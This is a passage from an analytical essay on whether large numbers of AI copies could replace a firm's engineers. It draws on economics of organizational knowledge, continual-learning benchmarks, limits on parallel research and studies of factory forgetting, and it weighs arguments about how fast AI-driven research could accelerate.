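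Written notes are more compact than full records, and agents already use them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system that turns feedback into short written lessons and retrieves them when relevant. With corrections, one model's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each correction was the verified solution to a task the agent had failed, so somebody had to know the right answer, and the pump firm has just dismissed the people who could provide it.

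More elaborate memory doesn't necessarily help. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that simply keeping past experience in context worked better than systems built to manage memory. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and later assignments build on earlier ones. The agents could save notes and skills, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and the assignments are hard in themselves, so these figures reflect general ability as well as learning.

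Dwarkesh has come to doubt that notes can ever be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once and leaves notes for the next, and he argues that no set of notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is strongest for skills that take practice, but much of a firm's knowledge doesn't, and one sentence would be enough to pass on what happened with the cracked casing. Still, he may be right that experience has to be trained into the model's weights for judgments such as whether a new design looks fragile. He had already written in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that human-level AI was not imminent unless models soon learned on the job.

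Retraining on a firm's own data is possible today, but according to *Learning on the Job*, it requires training infrastructure and new safety tests after every update, and new learning may overwrite old skills. Results so far are mixed. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that updating weights during use beat learning in context on one adversarial task and caused less forgetting, the opposite of the average result in Mirtaheri and colleagues. A more ambitious approach is to let the model choose how to change its weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model with 27 billion weights that can do this. The test was to repair a broken version of the model, which is still far from learning how a firm works.

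The cost of running its own weights would be less of an obstacle for a firm with a million copies than for a small firm. Servers run a set of weights efficiently only when they use it to generate many texts at once. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that one large model needs more than about 2,400. A single user with personal weights might need over 100 times as much computing per answer as users who share weights.

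Merging the copies is much less certain to work. If a thousand copies each retrain on a different project, the firm has a thousand different models, and the 2025 essay's argument depends on combining them. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh concedes that this may be harder than updating one set of weights and says only that it will be solved in time. The firm could instead collect the copies' finished work and train the next model on all of it. Byrnes doubts that this could go on for long, because the model would also learn its own mistakes, which would lead it to make more. Checking the work against experiments before training on it should help, so the method looks most promising where experiments are quick.

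Exchanging internal states is the most speculative channel. Dwarkesh imagines copies sending each other the numbers their networks compute instead of text, with almost no miscommunication. Meta has built models that reason in such numbers, but he offers no example of copies using them to share what they know about a firm. He also describes the receiver as an exact copy of the sender, but copies retrained on different projects would no longer be identical and might need some kind of translation to read each other's states. In a footnote, he suggests that firms may want to keep communication in discrete symbols anyway, because compressing a thought helps turn it into an insight.

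## The view that knowledge belongs to the organization

Copying works only for knowledge that a single AI can hold. If the pump firm's skill lies partly in how its people work together, no single engineer has that part, so an AI that learned everything one engineer knows would still lack it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that copies can replace an R&D organization, and it rests on much older work in economics and philosophy about what individuals know and can pass on.

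### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. But people at work also depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. Hayek also described a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. Statistics can't convey such knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other respects that may matter for the decision.

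A new AI copy can calculate the stresses in a casing, but it lacks local knowledge, such as the fact that the foundry's castings are worse in the week after a holiday. Hayek wanted to leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot". AI copies suit this approach fairly well, because a firm with a million of them can assign one to every machine and supplier, and the copies can pass on raw records instead of statistics.

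Local decisions still have to be coordinated, which in Hayek's account happens mainly through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A research department has no price that changes when one copy's result makes another copy's project pointless. The copies have to tell one another about such results, so they have to know who needs to hear about them.

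*The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System* (Tsoukas, 1996) makes a similar argument about single companies. Tsoukas adds that nobody can fully specify in advance which practical knowledge will matter, or when and where. So even engineers who want to help can't write a complete handover. A designer would explain the current projects but might leave out the lighter casing, because nobody planned to try it again.

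### Know-how that people can't put into words

Even the most careful handover would leave out some knowledge because, as Polanyi put it in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that a cyclist keeps her balance through many small movements that she can't describe. She relies on them while attending to the ride as a whole, and she could no longer ride if she attended only to them. Doctors rely on similar knowledge in diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students learn to recognize them only by practicing on patients under a teacher's guidance. The teacher's instructions always leave a gap that the student has to close by her own effort.

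An AI could still have tacit knowledge. Language models learn to write from examples, without anyone giving them the rules, so their skill is tacit in much the same sense. Polanyi describes experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, though they couldn't correctly say which ones. A copy could learn to recognize the sound of a failing bearing in a similar way if it had recordings of many bearings and a list of those that failed. But a technician who learned by listening for thirty years probably didn't record anything. Polanyi's argument limits what copies can learn from documents, but it applies much less to what they could learn from practice.

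### Routines as a firm's memory

In their 1982 theory of the firm, which owes much to Polanyi, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm keeps most of its working knowledge in its routines and remembers those routines by performing them.

Nelson and Winter describe the members of a firm as spending the day responding to messages. A message can be an order, a glance, the time on a clock or a half-finished part that arrives on a workbench. A skilled worker can't respond properly without knowing what the message calls for in that particular firm. Even words such as "promptly" or "too hot" have local meanings. A hand signal that tells a crane operator to lower the hook a little more, to use one of their examples, is useless unless both the signaller and the operator know it. Nelson and Winter accept that most of a firm's information is in its members' memories. But they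 argue that a list of what each member remembers would leave out how shared experience has fitted those memories to one another.

A copy of the pump firm's best designer would therefore bring only her half of each working relationship. A million copies would know how to get a quick answer from the test team but would have no test team to ask. Copying whole teams, as Dwarkesh suggests, deals with this much better than copying individual experts. Nelson and Winter describe something similar in human firms, which can build a second plant by using the first as a template. Nobody has to understand the whole plant. Each person in the new plant learns a job from whoever does it in the old one, and the jobs fit together because they already did in the old plant. So the theory allows for copying an organization, but only while the original is running, and the pump firm's owners shut theirs down over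 a weekend.

Firms without a template can struggle. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's story of a machine for blowing light bulbs that he saw in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. This anecdote can't show how common such failures are.

Nelson and Winter also describe routines as a truce among managers, workers and rival executives, who put up with existing arrangements because a change might reopen old disputes. AI copies with the same goals could drop the routines that only keep the truce, but they would have to know which ones those are. Levitt and March (1988) point out that routines pass on the lessons of past experience to people who know nothing of the experience itself. For example, the copies may find a rule that one supplier's test certificates must be checked twice. They can follow it without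 knowing the reason, but if the supplier replaces its managers, they can't tell whether the reason still applies.

Nelson and Winter say their theory fits a firm that makes hand tools better than it fits an R&D laboratory, whose main job is to produce change. They still find routines in the way a laboratory searches for solutions, and they think a firm innovates more easily if it can combine new ideas with existing routines that work reliably. At the pump firm, then, the theory applies more strongly to the workshop and the test team than to the design office.

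### Taking in new ideas

Research organizations also have to use discoveries from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm can recognize, understand and exploit outside knowledge only if it already knows something related. In one study they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, Lisp, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. A firm's own research therefore produces results and also keeps the firm able to understand other people's research. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer notices what it is missing, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout.

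Copies avoid much of this problem because their training covers most published fields. A pump firm that has ignored electronics for twenty years can have a thousand copies that understand it by tomorrow. But Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a firm can't simply hire the ability to absorb new ideas about its own products, because the people who use those ideas must also know the firm's needs, procedures and outside relationships. Cohen and Levinthal cite research finding that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, particularly in product and process development. A copy could understand a paper on a new alloy at once and still not see that the alloy solves the problem that ended work on the lighter casing.

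Copies may also be too similar to one another. Cohen and Levinthal hold that colleagues need enough common knowledge to communicate, and enough different knowledge to make connections that none of them would make alone. Copies with the same weights and briefing should understand one another very well but have little to add to one another's ideas. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a 2026 essay on AI and scientific institutions, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complaining that a model gave the same reflections on a book chapter each time he asked. The essay says he was describing the models of October 2025. Owners can make copies differ by giving them different records and projects, but the copies then have more to explain to one another, as human specialists do.

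Inside knowledge can also isolate an organization. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer they have worked together, and they suggest that a specialized internal language can make a firm resist outside ideas. A team of new copies would at least not start with a habit of communicating little with outsiders.

### One project against the whole economy

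In the AI debate, the best-known version of this view comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, after which one AI could quickly deliver advances that would take humans decades (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions make further inventions possible.

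Hanson doubted that any project could improve very far on its own. He imagined UberTool, a company that would choose a set of tools useful for making one another, improve them in secret and then take over one industry after another. He expected investors to be skeptical, since real companies get most of their improvements from outside. He also thought a mind's power comes mainly from a large stock of detailed knowledge, which grows piece by piece, and less from new designs for thinking. A lone AI project would have to trade with everyone else for that knowledge or reproduce it all.

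Yudkowsky replied that human brains have hardly changed over the period economic history covers. People can't rewrite their own brains or copy a colleague's skill, and they exchange ideas through slow channels such as speech. An AI that improved its own thinking would therefore change something that had stayed constant in all the economists' data. He pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes in our ancestors' brains led to abilities that chimpanzees lack. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could easily share what they had learned, so he expected the gains to stay with the project that made them.

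Events since then have partly supported both. Today's models got much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but a fairly simple general method turned that writing into skill in many fields, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. An AI project now starts with most of the world's published knowledge in its weights, so it has less need to trade for knowledge than Hanson supposed. It still depends on the unpublished know-how of chipmakers and other suppliers. Yudkowsky's reply was about how well an AI could think, but the pump firm's copies would not learn what a supplier has kept to itself by thinking better.

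### Why a firm's data are hard to reach

Knowledge can be hard to reach even inside the firm that owns it. In *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, Constantin (2024) draws on her work at Palantir, which sets up data systems for large organizations. She reports that manufacturers keep a lot of important data on paper or in scans that nobody can search. She heard of a major aerospace company that stored its quality test results as scanned, handwritten forms. Other data stay inside the machine that produced them, and the team running one machine may not be able to see data from the next.

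Permission can be a bigger obstacle than technology. Constantin writes that it is often easier to sell a large company software for millions of dollars than to get the access needed to make it work. Departments may have contradictory security rules. Some employees fear that a new system will replace them or make them look bad, and rival departments don't want to share. At one customer, a department of about ten data scientists existed to produce a single risk score. The head of the next department threw the score away because he didn't believe in probabilities between zero and one, and a newcomer could have read the whole database without learning that the score made no difference.

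Then somebody has to clean the data. Constantin gives the example of two columns with identical sensor readings. They may come from one sensor that the system recorded twice, or from two sensors that agreed because a setting was off during that run. The data don't show which, so the answer has to come from someone who knows the machine or can inspect it.

She concludes that AI will transform corporate R&D only as fast as people can negotiate access and adapt, and that much of the work will start again at each new client. Part of this is out of date, because the chatbots she tried in 2024 were disappointing at cleaning data and today's agents are far better at it. But the difficulty of combining data long predates chatbots. *Information Integration in the Enterprise*, which gives market figures for 2007, reports that combining data from different sources was thought to take about 40% of corporate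 IT budgets.

The pump firm's owners have removed the political obstacles, since nobody is left to guard the data, but they have also dismissed everyone who could explain the two columns.

### The collective brain

Both sides of the argument about copies can cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. His idea of a collective brain is that humans owe their technology less to individual cleverness than to learning from one another, so a group can build up skills over generations that no member could have invented alone. In a model he published in 2004, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

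Δz = −α + β(0.58 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical attempt falls short, β measures how much the attempts vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. Skill grows if N is large enough and declines if N is too small. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though other researchers dispute this explanation.

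People who expect a lot from copies, such as Dwarkesh, can point to the large N that a million copies would provide. But N enters only as a logarithm, so going from 1,000 learners to a million adds 6.9β to each generation's progress. Exact copies of the same weights lose nothing, so α is zero, but they also don't vary, so β is zero and nothing improves. Any improvement has to come from what the copies later learn separately, and if they pass it on in notes or merged weights, some of it will get lost and α will be positive again.

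People who think knowledge belongs to the organization can answer that N counts only those who learn from one another. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich compares two imaginary groups. In the first, geniuses each have a 10% chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. In the second, people each have a 0.1% chance and ten friends. If each friend who has the invention gives a person a 50% chance of learning it, about 18% of the geniuses end up with it, compared with 99.9% of the second group. A million brilliant copies that never read one another's results would be like the geniuses.

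AI can also increase output while weakening these connections. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites research by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, who found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but that the range of topics shrank by 4.6% and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is weak evidence about how groups of copies would behave, because human scientists have their careers to consider and those who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

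### Barriers that copies would share

Some of these obstacles exist only because organizations consist of people. Nelson and Winter note that workers may not want to reveal how easy their jobs are, or may not want a successor to learn. People also lose skills they rarely use, and they leave. A firm could save a copy that knows the test rig, leave it unused for three years and start it again with nothing forgotten. Copies with a common goal would have no reason to hide shortcuts from one another, if training had actually given them that goal.

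Nelson and Winter think firms remember mainly by doing, partly because writing everything down would cost too much. But an AI agent can record its work at little extra cost, and other copies can read the record in seconds. An organization made up of AI copies from the start could therefore keep far more of its knowledge in writing than a human firm does.

This is a better argument for starting new firms than for replacing the staff of old ones. One reader of Constantin's essay replied that a capable enough AI would not need to work through existing companies, because it could learn from published papers and public data and run its own experiments with robots. Constantin agreed that this was "potentially the whole game". In 2024, though, she expected that within a few years robots would handle only the experiments that are easiest to automate, and that the full range of a chemist's work would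 take much longer. A new pump firm would avoid the old one's office politics, but it would have to find out for itself how casings behave in cold weather.

Any newcomer, however able, lacks the facts that nobody recorded, but some are much easier to recover than others. A copy could explain the two identical columns in a few minutes if it could switch the setting on the machine. But it can't work out what a sales manager promised a customer by phone, and the customer may remember the promise differently. Smarter copies need fewer observations to reach a conclusion, and more copies can make more observations at once, but neither removes the need for observations.

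Nelson and Winter's account of replication suggests a cheaper option than keeping all 1,000 engineers or dismissing them all. They expect diminishing returns to experienced staff, since a few such people can save a new plant much of the cost of learning. If this also applies when the newcomers are AI copies, the pump firm might preserve much of its knowledge by keeping, say, fifty engineers for a year to work beside the copies. Those engineers would need a good reason to teach well, such as a job afterward.

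## The view that research can absorb only so many workers

Fifty engineers could teach the copies a lot about the pump firm, but they might not find useful work for a million copies. Trammell's argument is about this second problem. He published it in July 2026 as an article supported by a longer paper.

Trammell starts from a difference between production and research. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many pumps, since it can build an identical second factory. If it doubles its research department in the same way, both halves may design the same pump casing. Anyone can use the first blueprint any number of times, so the second is worth very little. Some repetition helps, because a second test can expose an error in the first, but the thousandth test of the same casing adds almost nothing.

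More researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or copies work on them at the same time, and then combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this parallelization technology. In his model, it puts a ceiling on how much effort research can absorb:

effective research effort = min(raw research effort, ceiling set by parallelization technology)

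His example is a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise this limit on the pace of improvement by letting them test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the whole factory much faster. The limit therefore depends on the tools available and isn't necessarily a physical one.

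### What a ceiling does to the numbers

In the usual takeoff equation, the exponent λ can make each additional researcher count for less, but a large enough number of researchers can still produce any pace of progress. Amdahl's law has a very different shape. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, presented it at a conference in 1967 to show how far extra processors could speed up a program. As *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains, some share of a program's steps must happen one after another, and the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by that share. If the share is s and there are N workers, the formula is:

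speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose researchers have to do a tenth of a project's work in sequence but can divide the rest evenly among any number of workers. The project can then go at most 10 times as fast as it would with one worker. A hundred workers would already make it 9.2 times as fast, and a million would make it just under 10 times as fast.

As a second example, suppose an AI company can absorb only 10,000 copies and λ is 0.4, which a forecaster in one online discussion called about the harshest penalty they had heard of. A million copies would then speed up progress by a factor of about 40, compared with about 250 without the ceiling.

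| Workers | Amdahl's law, a tenth in sequence | λ = 0.4, no ceiling | λ = 0.4, ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 250 | 40 |

The last two columns are the same up to 10,000 workers. A forecaster who studied only organizations up to that size could estimate λ perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of six about a million copies. Trammell thinks research has usually been in this position, because parallelization technology improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. If he is right, past growth rates contain very little information about where the ceiling is. This uncertainty is a serious problem for the takeoff models, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is low.

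Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the task stays the same size. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, compare this case with ones where the problem grows with the available computing power. If a tenth of the working time still goes to sequential steps but the task grows to fill the time, 100 workers do about 90 times as much as one. A participant in another online discussion objected to Amdahl's law on similar grounds, saying people forget that more resources also make new problems practical. A million copies might not finish the new casing much sooner than a hundred, but they could design pumps for customers the firm never had time to serve. For an AI company, the question is how many of these extra projects would lead to better AI.

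Research can also have a ceiling because AI can't yet do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that even with unlimited computing power, research capacity then can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labor, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times L when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the limit falls to 10 times L, the same as Amdahl's, with human tasks taking the place of sequential steps. But this ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, while Trammell's remains.

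### Steps that must follow one another

Trammell considers the reply that a company with enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all.

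Researchers have to choose their experiments, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. Some computations in a training run also need the output of previous ones. More chips let a company do more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires a technological advance such as faster chips.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when human-level AI is within reach of a crash program like the Manhattan Project, makes a similar distinction. Money speeds up a project more when researchers can try several approaches in parallel than when they must solve problems in a certain order or wait a long time for each test. At the pump firm, the copies could order castings in fifty alloys in the same week, but they couldn't test a casing until the foundry had made it, or correct the design until they knew where the casing had cracked.

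The feedback loop itself has another delay, because an improvement in AI software helps with research only after the company deploys it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed deployment delay to the standard equation and proves that software quality then stays finite at every date, even if r is above 1.

The delay rules out a literal singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast, which would still concern people worried about fast progress. In the long run, software quality is raised to the power r over each period equal to the delay. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.2, software that is 10 times as good as at the start becomes about 120 times as good a year later, and 20,000 times as good a year after that.

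### Work that copies have to coordinate

Even if every experiment finished instantly, the copies would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine those results. Duplication may be the easiest of these problems to solve. If a million copies each independently picked a project at random from a list of a million useful ones, they would start about 632,000 different projects and waste a little over a third of their effort. A shared list of who is doing what would prevent most of that waste. But if there were only 10,000 useful projects, a shared list would still leave 990,000 copies with nothing to add, and the firm would need to divide the projects more finely.

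Learning from results is harder on this scale. If every copy wrote one page a day, a copy that could take in 2,000 pages could read only 0.2% of a day's notes, so somebody has to decide who reads what. In a human firm, knowing how to decide this is largely institutional knowledge, because experienced managers know which test results the design office needs and which jobs they can safely separate. So when the pump firm lost its engineers, it also lost some of its parallelization technology.

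The firm could buy the more general part of that technology from outside. Trammell's example is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which let one project use more computing power at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) forecast that developers would increasingly train agents to cooperate, since many systems at the time relied on elaborate prompts. Such training might teach copies how to split up an ordinary software project, but it would not teach them which changes to this firm's casing affect the seals.

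### Three cases for an explosion

Since better AI can help to develop parallelization technology, the ceiling should rise as AI improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the conventional result holds, and the ceiling makes no difference.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
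- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

These cases can be simplified to fit the equation that Chan and colleagues use. Suppose the ceiling is proportional to A^θ, where A is software quality. Once there are more copies than research can absorb, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λθ−β), so progress accelerates only if θ is greater than 1/r. As another illustration, the table below uses their average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. It assumes that any ceiling that rises more slowly than the number of copies limits research from the first day.

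| Rise in the ceiling each time software quality doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% or more | 76% | 17 months |
| 74% | 93% | 55 months |
| 65% | 100% | Never |

A fairly small difference in how fast the ceiling rises can therefore determine whether an explosion happens within a year and a half, takes more than four years, or never happens. With Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, the ceiling would have to rise by more than 78% per doubling for progress to accelerate, and nobody knows how fast it will actually rise. Historical data can still count against an explosion in Trammell's model, because an r below 1 would prevent one whatever happened to the ceiling, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

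*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example of growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity, in which each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Such growth happens only in a narrow range of conditions, and duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of that range. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI will improve over the next few years may not care much whether the curve would eventually reach infinity.

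The ceiling may not matter yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, roughly estimates the current strength of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without more outside inputs, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise productivity in AI research by at least 15%. The estimate for the period since coding agents launched is about 9% per point, though there are signs that it has been rising. If that is roughly right, the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, even if there are enough ways to divide the work.

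### What Trammell concedes and how others reply

Although he criticizes the models, Trammell writes that automating R&D "will still probably produce a technological explosion". He thinks forecasters lack some of the evidence they need to predict one, and especially to say when it would happen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives more weight to the negative possibility in its summary, which says the constraints could delay "or even prevent" a singularity. Both statements fit the model, which allows all three cases.

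He also grants that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling sharply in one step. If it rose from 10,000 workers to 10 million, a million copies would be well below it, and the factor of 250 in the earlier illustration would apply after all. But the ceiling would rise this way only once, while the number of copies could keep growing.

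*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* makes the stronger claim that each copy can understand any text another copy produces. One commenter replied that they sometimes can't understand code they wrote the night before. Unlike a human programmer, an AI copy doesn't have to forget overnight, but a copy that receives finished code without the reasoning behind it is in much the same position as the commenter.

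Research can also speed up in ways that don't depend on the number of copies. Trammell mentions that each copy may get smarter and that copies won't leave to start rival companies. Developers could also make copies think in more varied ways than people on human teams do, though today's copies are much less varied.

In an online discussion of the article, one reader pointed out that the argument applies only to research. Robots that build more robots could still cause explosive economic growth, because a second robot factory is useful even if it is identical to the first. This follows from Trammell's own starting point, so it narrows his argument without contradicting it. The same reader expected better memory, continual learning and direct exchange of internal states to remove most of the coordination problem in the longer term. Experiments would still take time, so the sequential steps would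 then become the more important limit.

In an earlier exchange about AI research, one participant suggested modeling it as a network of discoveries, some of which depend on others. If the network is deep and narrow, extra workers help very little, but if it is wide, they can work around most slow steps. The forecaster who mentioned the figure of 0.4 doubted that such models would add much to what people could learn from economics and from how AI companies now divide their work. Relying on those sources is sensible for a moderate increase in staff, but Trammell's point about past data applies when the increase is to a million copies.

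The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that more agents mainly help to solve problems faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may even stop, though he admits he would like more experimental data. Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 60%. This fits the idea that research can't absorb unlimited effort, but it doesn't show that coordination is the reason, because a shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect. The blogger Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's essay to his readers, was unsure how much this matters while the underlying models are still improving so steadily.

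### The experiment he proposes

Trammell suggests giving the same well-defined research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The period has to be the same for every group because research gets harder as it advances, and this effect would otherwise be difficult to separate from the inefficiency of working in parallel. The results should show how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones mostly repeat or obstruct one another's work. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools and see how far this limit moves, as a first measurement of how quickly it can rise.

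The problem he has in mind is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. His paper also proposes studying the improvements that competitors have already made. Two teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, but if one improvement is useful only when another is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that every record comes with full details of the model's architecture, training curves and running time, so the data for such a study exist. But the competition doesn't capture improvements whose value depends on a model's size, and some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark.

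Agents in this competition would also have unusually good conditions, because they could read the whole history of the problem and a computer would score each attempt soon after they made it. The pump firm has an incomplete archive, one test rig and a casing that may take three winters to crack, so it could probably absorb far fewer copies than the speedrun.

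## What is lost when people leave and what can be copied

How much know-how the pump firm lost with its engineers is a separate question from how many copies it can absorb. Nobody has yet replaced a whole engineering staff with AI, but human organizations often go through partial versions of this. Factories stop production and start again, scientists try to rebuild a machine from someone else's article, and experts change employers. Each case separates people from documents, colleagues or equipment, so the results give some clues about where the know-how was.

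### Factories that forget

Factories usually get faster with practice. In the standard model, the labor needed to make one more unit falls by a fixed percentage every time total past output doubles. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* gives 20% as the traditional figure for aircraft. The model gives a plane finished fifteen years ago the same weight as one finished last month, so it assumes that factories lose none of what they learn.

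Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested this assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), using records from 16 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. The yards built nearly identical ships, so differences in their productivity are easier to interpret than usual. They assumed that each yard's experience shrank by a constant proportion every month and estimated the proportion that best fitted the records. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, a yard that stopped building ships would have about 3% of its experience left after a year.

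They also found that later yards started out more productive than the first yards had. Once a yard was running, though, it didn't seem to benefit from what the other yards were learning. So some know-how passed between organizations, but mostly when a new yard opened.

Later research has cast doubt on the high estimates of forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from primary sources in the National Archives and controlled for changes in what each yard was building. Productivity falls when a yard switches to a less familiar ship, and an economist who doesn't know about the switch could mistake the fall for forgetting. With these controls, Thompson found much less forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". The estimates of learning are also less certain than they first looked. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did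 the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that they change after accounting for investment in equipment, and that some of the yards' productivity gains came at the expense of quality.

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner is a better test because its production rate varied so much, from 4 to 42 planes a year. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labor that went into each one. Plane number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours per plane rose again, which the standard model can't explain.

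Benkard explains the rise with the same rule that Argote and her colleagues used:

E(t) = δ · E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is the company's experience in a given month, q is the number of planes it finishes in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Labor per plane is roughly proportional to E^(−0.63), so doubling experience cuts the labor by a little over a third. Benkard estimates δ at 0.96. Adding δ to the standard model accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation that the model left unexplained.

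| Estimate | Experience lost each month | Left after a year without production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, shipyards | 15% to 25% | 14% to 3% |
| Thompson, shipyards (Hidalgo's summary) | 3% to 6% | 69% to 48% |
| Benkard, TriStar | 4% | 61% |

He also considered other explanations. The machinists' union went on strike in late 1977, but output was already low at the time, and labor per plane peaked again in 1980. Hours per plane peaked when output was high, which fits a company that was training a lot of new people. If Lockheed had been paying idle workers to stay, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest.

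In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the TriStar in the same plants. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience carried over between the two versions, so the first short one took about 25% more labor than a standard one would have. The 70% figure is the least stable of his estimates, but it is surprisingly low for two versions of the same plane.

His data can't show whether the workers or the company forgot, and the union contract makes the two hard to separate. Lockheed had to fill vacancies from inside where it could, and senior workers could take junior workers' jobs during lay-offs. As many as ten people could change jobs because of one vacancy. A company could therefore lose a lot of experience even while most of its employees stayed, because they were no longer doing the jobs they knew.

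Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effect of turnover from the decay of workers' own skills. They found sizable skill decay, so an organization can lose know-how even if nobody leaves.

None of these studies is about research. Benkard notes that the industries where economists had found forgetting were all labor-intensive, with high turnover and a lot of learning by individual workers. That describes the pump firm's workshop better than its design office.

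### What written accounts leave out

A firm could protect itself against forgetting by writing everything down. One test is whether outsiders can do the work from the documents alone.

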